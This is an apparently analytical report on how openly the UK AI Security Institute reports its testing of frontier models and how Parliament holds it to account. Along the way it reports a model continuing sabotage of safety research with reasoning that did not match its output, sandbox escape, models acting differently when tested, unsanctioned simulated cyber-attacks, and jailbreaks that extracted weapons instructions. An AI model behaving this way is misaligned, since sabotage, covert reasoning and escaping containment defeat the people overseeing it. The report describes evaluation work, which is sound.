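# Transparency, public reporting and parliamentary scrutiny of AI safety institutes

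## What AI safety institutes do and to whom they answer

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies the risks they pose. It focuses on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The United Kingdom set up the first institute in November 2023. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries that now have something similar, including France and Japan. The British institute's main job is to examine new models, often before the public can use them, and much of what it learns from this work stays private. It also publishes research, releases testing software and funds outside scientists.

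The government launched the UK's AI Safety Institute around the time of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It grew out of a taskforce that the investor Ian Hogarth had chaired for about six months. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), called recent advances in AI rapid and unpredictable. The fullest explanation of what ministers wanted from an institute is in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), the transcript of a House of Commons hearing six days after the summit. Emran Mian, a senior DSIT official, told MPs that companies rushing to market should not be "marking their own homework", and that the science of testing was young enough to need public money. Matt Clifford, who had represented the Prime Minister in preparing the summit,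 said that private firms do not know enough about the worst cyber and biological threats to test for them. He also expected competition to put pressure on the firms' own checks. He said OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious rival, and would be under heavy pressure to release its successor sooner.

The government gave the institute £100 million for that financial year and the next, and promised to keep funding at that level until the end of the decade. By October 2026 it had more than 100 technical specialists, according to the AI minister's written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026).

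The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in the week of the Bletchley summit and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. It is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025, when Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, announced the change. The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, and by the end of that year they had tested one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*.

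### How a pre-deployment test runs

By February 2024, AISI had begun pre-deployment testing, in which someone outside the developer tests a model before its release. Testimony, ministers' answers and the institute's posts describe the procedure fairly well.

The institute and the developer first negotiate terms of access. Clifford told MPs that these were very complex documents because they involved commercial secrets, intellectual property and security. In November 2023 the institute was negotiating terms with three leading developers.

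The developer then gives the testers access to the model. Clifford set out the principle that government should get the model in whatever form the public will get it. If the public will use a chatbot, testers can work through a chatbot. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), testers need to be able to do the same. If the developer plans to give the whole model away, testers need the whole model. The version they receive may still be unfinished. In November 2025, for example, AISI described tests on a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

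AISI's first technical report, in May 2024, covered tests of models' cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, their ability to act as agents (to carry out tasks with little human help), and the strength of their safeguards. In the simpler tests, researchers put hundreds of questions to a model and software scores the answers. In others, a model has to carry a cyber-attack through many steps inside a simulated network. To test safeguards, researchers act as attackers and look for "jailbreaks", inputs that get a model to give help it should refuse.

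The results go privately to the developer, along with suggested fixes, and they inform decisions inside government. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to an MP's question in April, Narayan (2026) said that AISI had tested more than 30 models and that its findings lead to "tangible changes" before release. He gave no example, so outsiders cannot check the claim from the answer. The number is not very informative either, because Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, had already given "over 30" six months earlier, and AISI had published results on further models in between.

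Publication is the last step, if it happens at all. In January 2026 an MP asked which companies had given AISI early access to their latest models. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on this, for commercial and security reasons, and that AISI aims to publish results where those sensitivities allow. Some findings also reach the public through the system card, which the developer writes and publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards.

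The institute cannot stop a release at any point in this procedure. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the company and the public body disagree about a model's safety.

### Voluntary access and what it costs

Developers grant voluntary access by agreement and can refuse it, because no law requires it. At Bletchley, nine companies promised to work with governments on testing their next models for extreme risks. The companies were the seven that had already made safety commitments to the White House, plus the French firm Mistral and Elon Musk's X. The governments were those of the G7 countries, Singapore, South Korea and Australia. Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, asked Clifford how firm the promise was. He said the agreement was non-binding and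 that in theory the companies could "walk away from it tomorrow", though he believed they had entered it in good faith.

Few details of the access agreements are public. Clifford told the MPs about "logging-free access", under which the developer does not use the testers' inputs in any later version of the model. A list of the government's test questions on biological weapons, for example, would itself be sensitive. He also said that the institute was not asking for full model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. He said the tests did not need the weights because the public would not get them either. Later announcements describe partnerships more than access terms. AISI reported a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a collaboration with Microsoft on high-risk capabilities and safeguards in May 2026.

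A developer can influence what an institute publishes without a formal veto or a threat. The institute will want access to the developer's next model, and a report that embarrasses the company or reveals a trade secret could make that access harder to get. The institute therefore has a reason to clear drafts with the developer, leave things out, or publish nothing. This also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether an institute withheld a finding because it would help terrorists or because it would displease the company.

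AISI and the developers depend on each other. Developers get expert testing that draws on knowledge of threats they lack, and they can tell customers that a government body has examined their product. That may be why the arrangement has lasted three years, but it is fragile. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that in September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI, and that AISI regained access only after 17 days. AISI had no legal means of objecting.

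### What it means to hold an institute to account

A widely used definition by Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum (*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, 2007). The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a minister, a parliament, a court or an auditor. The consequences need only be possible, and they range from bad publicity to a formal penalty.

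By this definition, an institute that posts papers on its website is transparent, but it has not been held to account until a specific person or body can question it about them and act on the answers. Any attempt to check an institute can therefore be assessed by what information the institute gave, who could question it, and what followed.

At a hearing in November 2023, Mian told MPs the institute's budget and general approach, and said there were clear limits to how much it could do in the open, especially when testing capabilities that bear on national security. Butler asked whether the committee could see, in private if necessary, the presentations of early test results that the institute had shown to companies and governments at the summit. Mian said he would take the request away and reply later, so the MPs left the hearing with general information but no test results.

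Outsiders in Britain have five main instruments:

- An annual report tells Parliament and the public what a body, or the department above it, did and spent in the year.
- A select committee is a group of MPs or peers that examines a department or subject, takes evidence and publishes reports to which the government replies.
- A written question lets any MP or peer ask a minister for information, and the minister publishes an answer, which may be a refusal.
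- A freedom of information request lets anyone ask a public body for its records, which it must release unless an exemption in the law applies.
- An audit is an examination by an independent body, for central government the National Audit Office, of how public money was spent and what it bought.

Methods of scrutiny differ in what they can uncover. A written question takes an MP almost no effort but rarely allows an immediate follow-up. A committee can press a witness for an hour, and an auditor can see papers closed to everyone else.

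### Where the British institute sits in government

Until July 2026, AISI was part of DSIT, the technology secretary answered for it, and the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee examined the department. That month, Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke DSIT up. *Machinery of Government changes*, a UK government fact sheet of 22 July, placed AI strategy and AISI in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. It placed science and innovation in an enlarged business department, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). Two days later, the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* placed AISI more specifically in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new unit that combines No. 10 with core Cabinet Office functions. At the end of November, the footer of AISI's website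 still placed it in DSIT.

Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for Artificial Intelligence, is the minister responsible for AISI. He attends Cabinet and reports to Parliament on AISI's work from the Cabinet Office. A September letter from Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, also lists Narayan as a minister in BIST. AISI's directors are Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Cat Little runs the Cabinet Office as its permanent secretary, under the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, who is the country's most senior civil servant.

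The institute is now very close to the Prime Minister. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also his adviser on AI until the end of September 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). In November its directors wrote to him directly and warned, with much stated uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outrun the ability to control them (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day and promised to release all of it that afternoon, according to the transcript Byrne posted in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). In this case MPs and the public learned what AISI thought within a day or so because the Prime Minister wanted them to.

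It is harder to say which committee is responsible. The Commons reorganised its committees in September to match the new departments. The old science committee was to keep an official remit over only the Government Office for Science, according to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026). Now called the Science and Technology Committee, it did take evidence that month on the break-up of DSIT, as its *Machinery of government changes* (2026) records. The business committee became the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee and has taken the lead on AI safety. It scheduled de Zoete and Little as witnesses for 13 October, according to its *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). Yet its stated remit is BIST and its associated bodies, which do not include AISI. Another committee, on public administration and constitutional affairs, has traditionally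 covered the Cabinet Office. Byrne's business committee questions AISI by choice, and a later chair could drop the subject.

AISI has no legal basis of its own. After the 2024 election the new Labour government promised it one, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, a note from a society of technology lawyers, but the stated aim was only to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers. Ministers have since sounded less committed. When an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems. When a peer asked about binding regulatory functions, Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, spoke of AISI's commitment to scientific research. Rough (2026) noted in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing,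 that by October 2026 the government had still not introduced the binding rules for frontier developers that Labour's manifesto had promised. The European AI Office, by contrast, has legal powers over developers under the EU's AI Act.

AISI's lack of a founding statute affects its own accountability as much as its power over companies. When Parliament creates a public body by statute, it usually defines the body's purpose and requires it to report every year. Without a statute, ministers could rename AISI in a speech and move it to another department with a fact sheet, and they can decide how much it tells the public about its work.

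## Published test reports on named models

AISI's reports on named models are its most useful publications for outsiders, because readers can connect a result with a particular product and ask the company about it. AISI has published about ten of these reports since 2024, most of them in 2026.

### The joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

AISI and the US institute first shared results of parallel testing on 19 November 2024, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). They had tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 28 days earlier. A joint report on OpenAI's o1 followed on 18 December, 13 days after that model's release. Both developers saw the findings before releasing their models.

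NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* lists four areas in which the institutes tested Sonnet: biology, cyber capabilities, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. They tested o1 in the first three only. Each institute ran its own tests. In many of them, the model worked as an agent. Software gave it a goal and tools, then ran the commands it proposed and showed it the results until it succeeded or ran out of turns. The table gives the main scores from the Sonnet overview and from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. "Best other model" means the highest scorer among the models the institutes ran for comparison, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

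| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best other model (Nov.) | o1 | Best other model (Dec.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

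Neither model performed much better than models the public could already use. The clearest exception was in cryptography, where o1 solved three challenges that no other model in the comparison had solved. But o1's results may understate its abilities, because the version the institutes received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, and the testers had to build workarounds.

The percentages also rest on small numbers of tasks. In the technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) counted 13 cyber tasks at apprentice level, meaning tasks for someone with one to three years of professional experience, so a difference of ten percentage points is little more than one task. The upgraded Sonnet scored 36% at this level in the November report and 46% in the December report, where it served as a comparison, and neither overview explains the change. The o1 technical report also contains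 two figures for o1 at this level, 46% in a summary and 36% in the detailed results. Outsiders can find such discrepancies only because the institutes published the scores and described the tests.

Only the US institute published biology results. It used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Without extra tools, Sonnet did significantly worse than human experts in every category except reading tables from research papers. With software for handling biological data, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. AISI also tested biology, but according to both reports it "is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time".

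The US institute got past Sonnet's safeguards in most cases using publicly known jailbreaks, and AISI routinely got past them using a mix of public and private jailbreaks. Both institutes added that other developers' models had the same weakness. OpenAI had given them a version of o1 without all the protections planned for release, which may be why the o1 report has no safeguard results.

Neither report gives a verdict on safety. In the technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned against taking the results as a sign that any system was "safe or appropriate for release". The institutes had limited time, covered a narrow set of risks, and expected users to get around the safeguards in ways the institutes had missed. The o1 report has a similar warning.

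Other people could still draw conclusions from the results. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, cited the biology and safeguard results for Sonnet as evidence of "significant shortcomings" in the state of AI safety. That reading relies heavily on the test with extra tools, and a sceptic could use the same set of figures to point to the weaker scores without them.

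### What AISI has published since

AISI published no other test reports on named models for eleven months after the o1 report, judging by the titles and summaries in its list of posts. The table shows its main reports on Anthropic and OpenAI models since then.

| Published | Models | Timing | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 | Same week as the release of Opus 4.5 | Misalignment |
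| 13 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 days after announcement | Cyber |
| 27 April 2026 | Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and two older models | 20 days after announcement of Mythos Preview | Sabotage of safety research |
| 30 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | After general release | Cyber |
| 28 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 25 days after the system card | Unsanctioned attacks in simulations |

UK AISI's November 2025 post, *Investigating models for misalignment*, dealt with a different kind of risk from the 2024 reports. Alignment tests try to find out whether a model will misbehave when nobody has asked it to, whereas capability tests measure what it can do when asked. Methods for alignment testing are much less mature. In the April follow-up, UK AISI simulated a model working inside an AI company and tested whether it would sabotage research meant to make later models safer.

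The report on Claude Mythos Preview drew more attention. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and security experts widely cited its findings.

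UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at expert level, where no model had completed any task before April 2025. AISI also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It did not finish "Cooling Tower", a simulation built around industrial equipment.

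AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. It drew no stronger conclusion because the simulated networks had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI advised businesses on basic security but gave no view on whether Anthropic should release the model.

A month later, UK AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). In May, AISI also disclosed an internal estimate from February that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its November estimate had been 8 months. By the time AISI published the February estimate, Mythos Preview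 and GPT-5.5 had already beaten that trend too.

GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of AISI's simulated attacks. Willison (2026) noted in *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities* that AISI had found it comparable to Mythos, but that anyone could already use it. A warning about Mythos Preview gave defenders some time to prepare, but AISI's assessment of GPT-5.5 came after attackers and defenders already had the model.

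AISI's September post on GPT-6 Astra covers supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that the real target depends on. In AISI's simulations, the model carried out such attacks without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, more than three weeks before AISI published its own account.

In July 2026, AISI also published two comparisons that did not depend on a developer's cooperation in the same way. One covered open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The other was a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, done with CAISI, which also publishes its own reports on Chinese models.

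Most of the results in this record are from cyber tests, and almost none are from chemical or biological tests. Apart from the two 2024 reports that contained only American results, no title or summary in AISI's list mentions a chemical or biological test result for a named frontier model. AISI clearly has such results, because it told The New York Times that it had got AI systems to share instructions for making chemical and biological weapons. It does publish other biology research. In October 2026 it posted a study of specialised protein models and another on whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from published papers.

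### Findings in system cards

For some tests, the developer's system card is the only public record. When Anthropic released the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it disclosed that AISI had tested a near-final version and shared the results with the US institute. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* quotes this passage and infers that AISI had only shallow access, reasoning that Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. This is a guess, and AISI's list has no report on the test that could confirm or correct it. In the system card for o1, OpenAI acknowledged the tests by the two institutes but said they were "not included in this report".

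Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview has much more, with one passage on outside cyber tests and another on outside alignment tests. Anthropic does not name the testers, but the details match AISI's work. The cyber passage reports that the model was the first to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network but failed on a simulation of industrial equipment. The alignment passage describes tests for sabotage of safety research that compared the model with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Both passages contain British spellings such as "behaviour" and "defences", while the rest of the card mostly uses American ones, so the testers may have supplied some of the wording.

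Readers can compare the card's account of the cyber tests with AISI's own post, published six days later. Both have the same main conclusion, that the model can attack small networks with weak security from start to finish, but they differ in the details.

| Point | Anthropic's card | AISI's post |
|---|---|---|
| Time an expert would need for the network attack | Over 10 hours | 20 hours |
| Success rate on that attack | Not given | 3 of 10 attempts |
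| Expert-level capture-the-flag score | Not given | 73% |
| Escape from a closed test environment | Succeeded through known flaws, failed against a well-configured one | Not covered |
| Failure on the industrial simulation | Treated as a limit on the model's improvement | Does not necessarily show weakness with industrial systems |

Not all of the card's differences from AISI's post soften the findings. Because it omits the 3-in-10 figure, Anthropic's description could make the model look more reliable at the attack than it was. The card also includes results on escaping from a sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely, that AISI left out.

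The most telling difference concerns the industrial simulation, which the model failed to complete. Anthropic argued that this failure showed a limit to how far the model had advanced. AISI explained that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the simulation, so the result was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The card did not mention where the model got stuck. A newer version of the model completed the same simulation five weeks later, but that does not establish what the April version could have done.

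Anthropic published unflattering results from the alignment tests. The testers placed Mythos Preview partway through a task in which sabotage of research had already begun. An early version continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its written reasoning did not match its output, which the card describes as a sign of covert behaviour. The testers found no sabotage in tasks where they had not started it themselves, but they warned against reading too much into that because the model could often tell a test from real use.

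A system card can therefore be informative, and it can reach the public sooner than an institute's own report. But the developer decides which results to publish, whether to name the tester and how to interpret the findings, and it can get an outside group's work wrong. A day after publishing the Mythos card, Anthropic corrected its account of Eleos AI Research's findings on the model's welfare to match the latest version of Eleos's report. If an institute publishes nothing itself, outsiders cannot check the card against the institute's own account.

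The developer also gives the verdict on risk. In the same card, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks from Mythos Preview remained low, and said that it had included outside test results in its overall assessment. Outsiders cannot tell how much weight Anthropic gave AISI's results or whether AISI agreed with the conclusion.

### Thirty models and two reports

Narayan told an MP on 28 October 2025 that AISI had tested over 30 models. How many of those tests the public could read about depends on what counts as a report. A fairly strict rule counts only AISI posts that report test results and name the tested model in the title or summary. By that date, two posts met this rule, the one on the upgraded Sonnet and the one on o1, which is less than 7% of the models tested.

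The two joint reports also contain scores for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1-preview, an earlier version of o1. Under a looser rule that counts these, the public had AISI's results for five models, or at most one in six. Counting research papers that used named models in experiments would raise the number further, though few were designed to assess a particular product before or around its release.

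The figure of 30 is also imprecise, because Narayan did not say whether two versions of the same model count as two, or how thorough a test had to be to count. It includes tests both before and after release, so it is not a count of pre-deployment tests. Ministers do not say which models AISI tests, so outsiders cannot list the tested models that lack a published report.

For the great majority of models AISI had tested by then, MPs and journalists had no AISI report to question the company about. The ratio is not evidence that AISI was withholding 28 alarming reports, since some of the tests may have been brief or found nothing that users did not already know. It is also unclear from the ratio whether AISI, a minister or a developer that objected to publication made the decision in each case. AISI did pool results from two years of testing in its Frontier AI Trends Report that December.

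AISI published six more reports in the next twelve months, counted under the strict rule and excluding a post about an incident in its own testing. This is an improvement on the earlier two in two years. Without an exact total of models tested, it is impossible to say whether the share with a published report has risen.

### The case for holding results back

AISI's published reports only partly justify secrecy. In the o1 technical report, AISI explained why it wrote 32 of its 47 cyber tasks privately. Private tasks can represent particular kinds of plausible misuse, and they are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data. A model that had seen the answers in training would score highly without having the skill.

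That is a good reason to keep the questions secret, but a weak one for withholding the scores. AISI published scores from private cyber tasks without publishing most of the tasks, and the joint reports do not explain why it could not do the same for biology. Ministers' security argument is probably stronger for biology than for cyber. A would-be attacker can use a score to choose a model. A company that reads about a new hacking capability can update its software and tighten its access controls, but most people can do very little if they learn that a chatbot is good at helping with a pathogen.

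In May 2026, for example, a New York Times reporter watched four AISI experts send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe for anthrax. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said of such tests, "We try really hard to get the answers out." The newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot, for safety reasons.

There is a case for naming the model even here. The same article reports that AISI found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. If all of them can be broken, naming one helps an attacker less than it might seem, although some are surely easier to break than others. Davies said that the companies try to fix what AISI finds and report back. But readers don't know whose chatbot gave out the anthrax recipe, so they can't ask the company whether it has fixed the problem.

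## Progress reports and the Frontier AI Trends Report

Besides its reports on named models, AISI publishes progress reports and yearly reviews of its own work, and it sometimes releases test results without naming the models. AISI has no founding statute, so no law sets the contents or timing of these documents.

### Four progress reports

Ian Hogarth, who chaired the taskforce and then the institute, wrote four progress reports between September 2023 and May 2024. The government's website labels the first three "independent report", although Hogarth was reporting on a body he led. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's *Second progress report* (2023), he compared them to the updates that start-ups send to investors, and they do read that way, with news of hires, partners and plans. Unlike investors, however, people reading them on a government website cannot question the author or refuse to provide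 more money.

Hogarth's main measure of progress was the research team's combined years of experience in frontier AI. The Frontier AI Taskforce's *First progress report* (2023) put it at 50 years, up from 3 in June, when the department had one frontier AI researcher. He introduced the measure rather casually ("If this is our metric"). Seven weeks later, he wrote that the taskforce had promised to hold itself accountable for it, and the figure had reached 150. In February, Hogarth's *Third progress report* (2024) called it the institute's "core KPI" (key performance indicator) and put it at 168. AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published three months later, did not include it.

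It was a weak measure anyway. Hiring one senior person can add ten years to it, and it doesn't measure the quality of the tests or what developers did with the results.

The third report included a more useful target of growing from 23 technical researchers to between 50 and 60 by the end of 2024. It also disclosed that one senior researcher was returning to academia and that another, whom the taskforce had announced in October, would have a different role. By May the team had passed 30. AISI's review of its first year, published that November, gave no staff figure, so readers could not tell from it whether the institute was close to its target.

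### The anonymous results of May 2024

On the same day as the fourth progress report, AISI (2024) published its first test results. They covered five language models from major developers, all already in public use, which AISI called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Each model kept its colour across tests, so readers could compare the models but not identify them. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that it was also unclear whether AISI had tested the latest versions.

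In chemistry and biology, AISI asked more than 600 private questions and compared the answers with those of human experts, who could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. Most of the models did about as well as the experts. In cybersecurity, the best models solved over half of a set of challenges for high-school students but made little progress on university-level ones. Purple and Blue, working as agents, completed 20–40% of the tasks that would take a software engineer less than an hour and none of the long ones.

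AISI reported safeguard results for four models. Under fairly basic attacks, all four complied with almost every harmful question at least once in five tries. Even without an attack, the model labelled Green answered up to 28% of AISI's private set of harmful questions.

The case for hiding Green's name is weak. Anyone could already use the model, so a person with bad intentions could find out how it behaved by asking it. The name would have been much more useful to a school choosing a chatbot for its pupils. AISI gave each developer the detailed findings on its own model, but did not explain in the post why it withheld the names from everyone else.

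Anonymity also makes mistakes harder to sort out. The post makes two incompatible statements about whether Green was tested on the longer agent tasks. Five months later, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* counted four models in its published results, while the original post had five. In May, AISI had also said it was setting up an external panel to review future publications, but neither of its later yearly reviews mentions the panel.

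### The Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI did not publish another broad set of results until 18 December 2025. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it acknowledged that it had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. It now thought the public needed them too, because AI was advancing so quickly.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* pools two years of tests on more than 30 models. This is aggregate reporting, in which an institute publishes results from many models without saying which model scored what. For most tests, AISI had each model attempt each task ten times and averaged the success rates. It then plotted the scores against the models' release dates and drew a line through the best score so far. The line rises when a model beats all earlier ones and otherwise stays flat, even if a new model scores poorly.

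| Area | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9% success, late 2023 | About 50%, 2025 |
| Software tasks that take a person an hour or more | Under 5% success, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Biology questions, against PhD-level experts | 40% below the experts, 2022 | 60% above them, 2025 |
| Simplified steps towards a model copying itself | Under 5% success, early 2023 | Over 60% for two models, summer 2025 |
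| Expert time needed to break safeguards on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

The biology figures are relative to the experts' score, which was only 38%. A model that scored 60% higher than the experts would get about 61% of the marks.

The report also includes studies of people. In one, non-experts who used AI to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one as people who had only the internet. In a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, a third had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year. AISI also searched over 2,700 records of its tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming. It found no explicit reasoning about doing so, though a few models detected that they were being tested and behaved differently.

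The UK government was fairly open about the report's limits. It said in a press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that the report was neither a forecast nor an assessment of current real-world risk, and that it made no policy recommendations. The AI Security Institute (AISI) added that it might be underestimating what models can do, because it often cannot fine-tune them and does not always build the best supporting software. In one experiment, better software raised a model's cyber score by nearly ten percentage points. AISI says that by July 2026 it had also found that letting models use more computing power changed both their measured ability and how fast the most advanced models appeared to improve. The rates of progress shown in the Trends Report therefore depend partly on how much computing power AISI allowed.

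The press release described some findings less carefully. It said that no model in AISI's tests had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour", whereas AISI had said only that it had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves or underperform without prompting. The press release also said an expert-level cyber task needed "up to 10 years" of experience, where AISI had written at least ten. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* repeated both of the press release's statements.

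AISI and the government promised regular editions but did not say how often they would appear. In mid-November 2026, AISI's list of posts had no second edition, although the first was less than a year old. AISI has instead updated individual figures. In May it shortened the report's estimate of the doubling time of cyber tasks, which had been about eight months. In July it reported that open-weight models' lag behind closed models on cyber had narrowed from the six to ten months seen through most of 2025.

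### What one chart can tell a reader

The last row of the table comes from a chart of two unnamed systems, Model A and Model B. For each system, an expert at AISI looked for and found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many harmful requests. This took ten minutes for Model A, using a weakness that was already public, and more than seven hours for Model B, which required a new attack.

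This shows that the best protection against biological misuse got much stronger within about six months, but that an expert could still get through it. That helps a minister decide whether safeguards alone will be enough. It also corrects any impression from the May 2024 results that safeguards are bound to fail as soon as someone tries to get past them.

The chart is much less useful to someone choosing a product. AISI warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the test does not measure whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them. Model A's ten-minute result therefore does not show how dangerous it was. The chart also does not identify the developer with the weaker protection. AISI does not say whether the same company made both models, so the 40-fold difference could be one developer's improvement or a gap between two developers. The press release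 called it a change "between model generations", which suggests one developer's improvement. Elsewhere in the report, AISI compares two recent models from different providers and also finds a large gap.

The chart also does not show whether anyone acted on a warning. Model A's weakness was public knowledge, so its developer could have known about it before AISI's test. The report does not record when AISI told the developer, what it recommended, or whether the same attack still worked in December 2025.

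### The publications as annual reports

AISI's yearly reviews are the closest it comes to an annual report on itself. *Our First Year* (Ilott and Leung, November 2024) said that AISI had evaluated 16 models. It also said that AISI never endorses a model as safe, and that it cannot publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) listed ten achievements. Beaumont, then the institute's director, had joined a few months earlier.

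One of his headings is "We tested more frontier AI systems than ever before", but the only total he gives is more than 30 models since the institute began. The institute had tested 16 by November 2024, which leaves at least 15 for the following 13 months. The heading may well be true, since "more than 30" could mean 35, but the published totals are too vague to confirm it.

The table compares the progress reports and yearly reviews with what an annual report might be expected to contain.

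| Item | Progress reports and yearly reviews | Other official documents |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | No total | £100 million at the start, in the founding paper; spending belongs in the department's accounts |
| Staff | Technical researchers: 23, then over 30, in 2024; no figure in either yearly review | Over 100 technical specialists, in a ministerial statement of October 2026 |
| Targets | 50 to 60 researchers by the end of 2024; no measurable target in the yearly reviews | Research priorities, in an agenda of May 2025 |
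| Models tested | 16, then over 30, without a list | The same total in ministers' answers, also without a list |
| Models refused | Nothing | No "running commentary" on access, in a minister's answer |
| Recommendations to developers | No count; "dozens of vulnerabilities" found in work with OpenAI and Anthropic | No count in ministers' answers or the Trends Report factsheet |
| Recommendations adopted | No count | "Tangible changes", in a minister's answer, without an example |

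Other documents supply the missing information on money and staff reasonably well, though a reader has to know where to look. Hogarth's first report explained that the taskforce's spending would go into the annual report and accounts of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and that its ministers answered to Parliament. DSIT's founding paper made AISI's later funding conditional on the institute showing that it still needed that much public money. Neither yearly review makes that case, though it would be a natural subject for one.

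The gaps on refusals and recommendations matter more, because AISI's value depends on getting access to models and persuading developers to fix them. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) claims that AISI's findings strengthen safeguards and help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions". Beaumont writes in a heading that AISI "helped fix" vulnerabilities. Neither document gives the number fixed, so readers can't tell whether developers fixed nearly all the vulnerabilities AISI found or hardly any.

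### The argument over aggregate reporting

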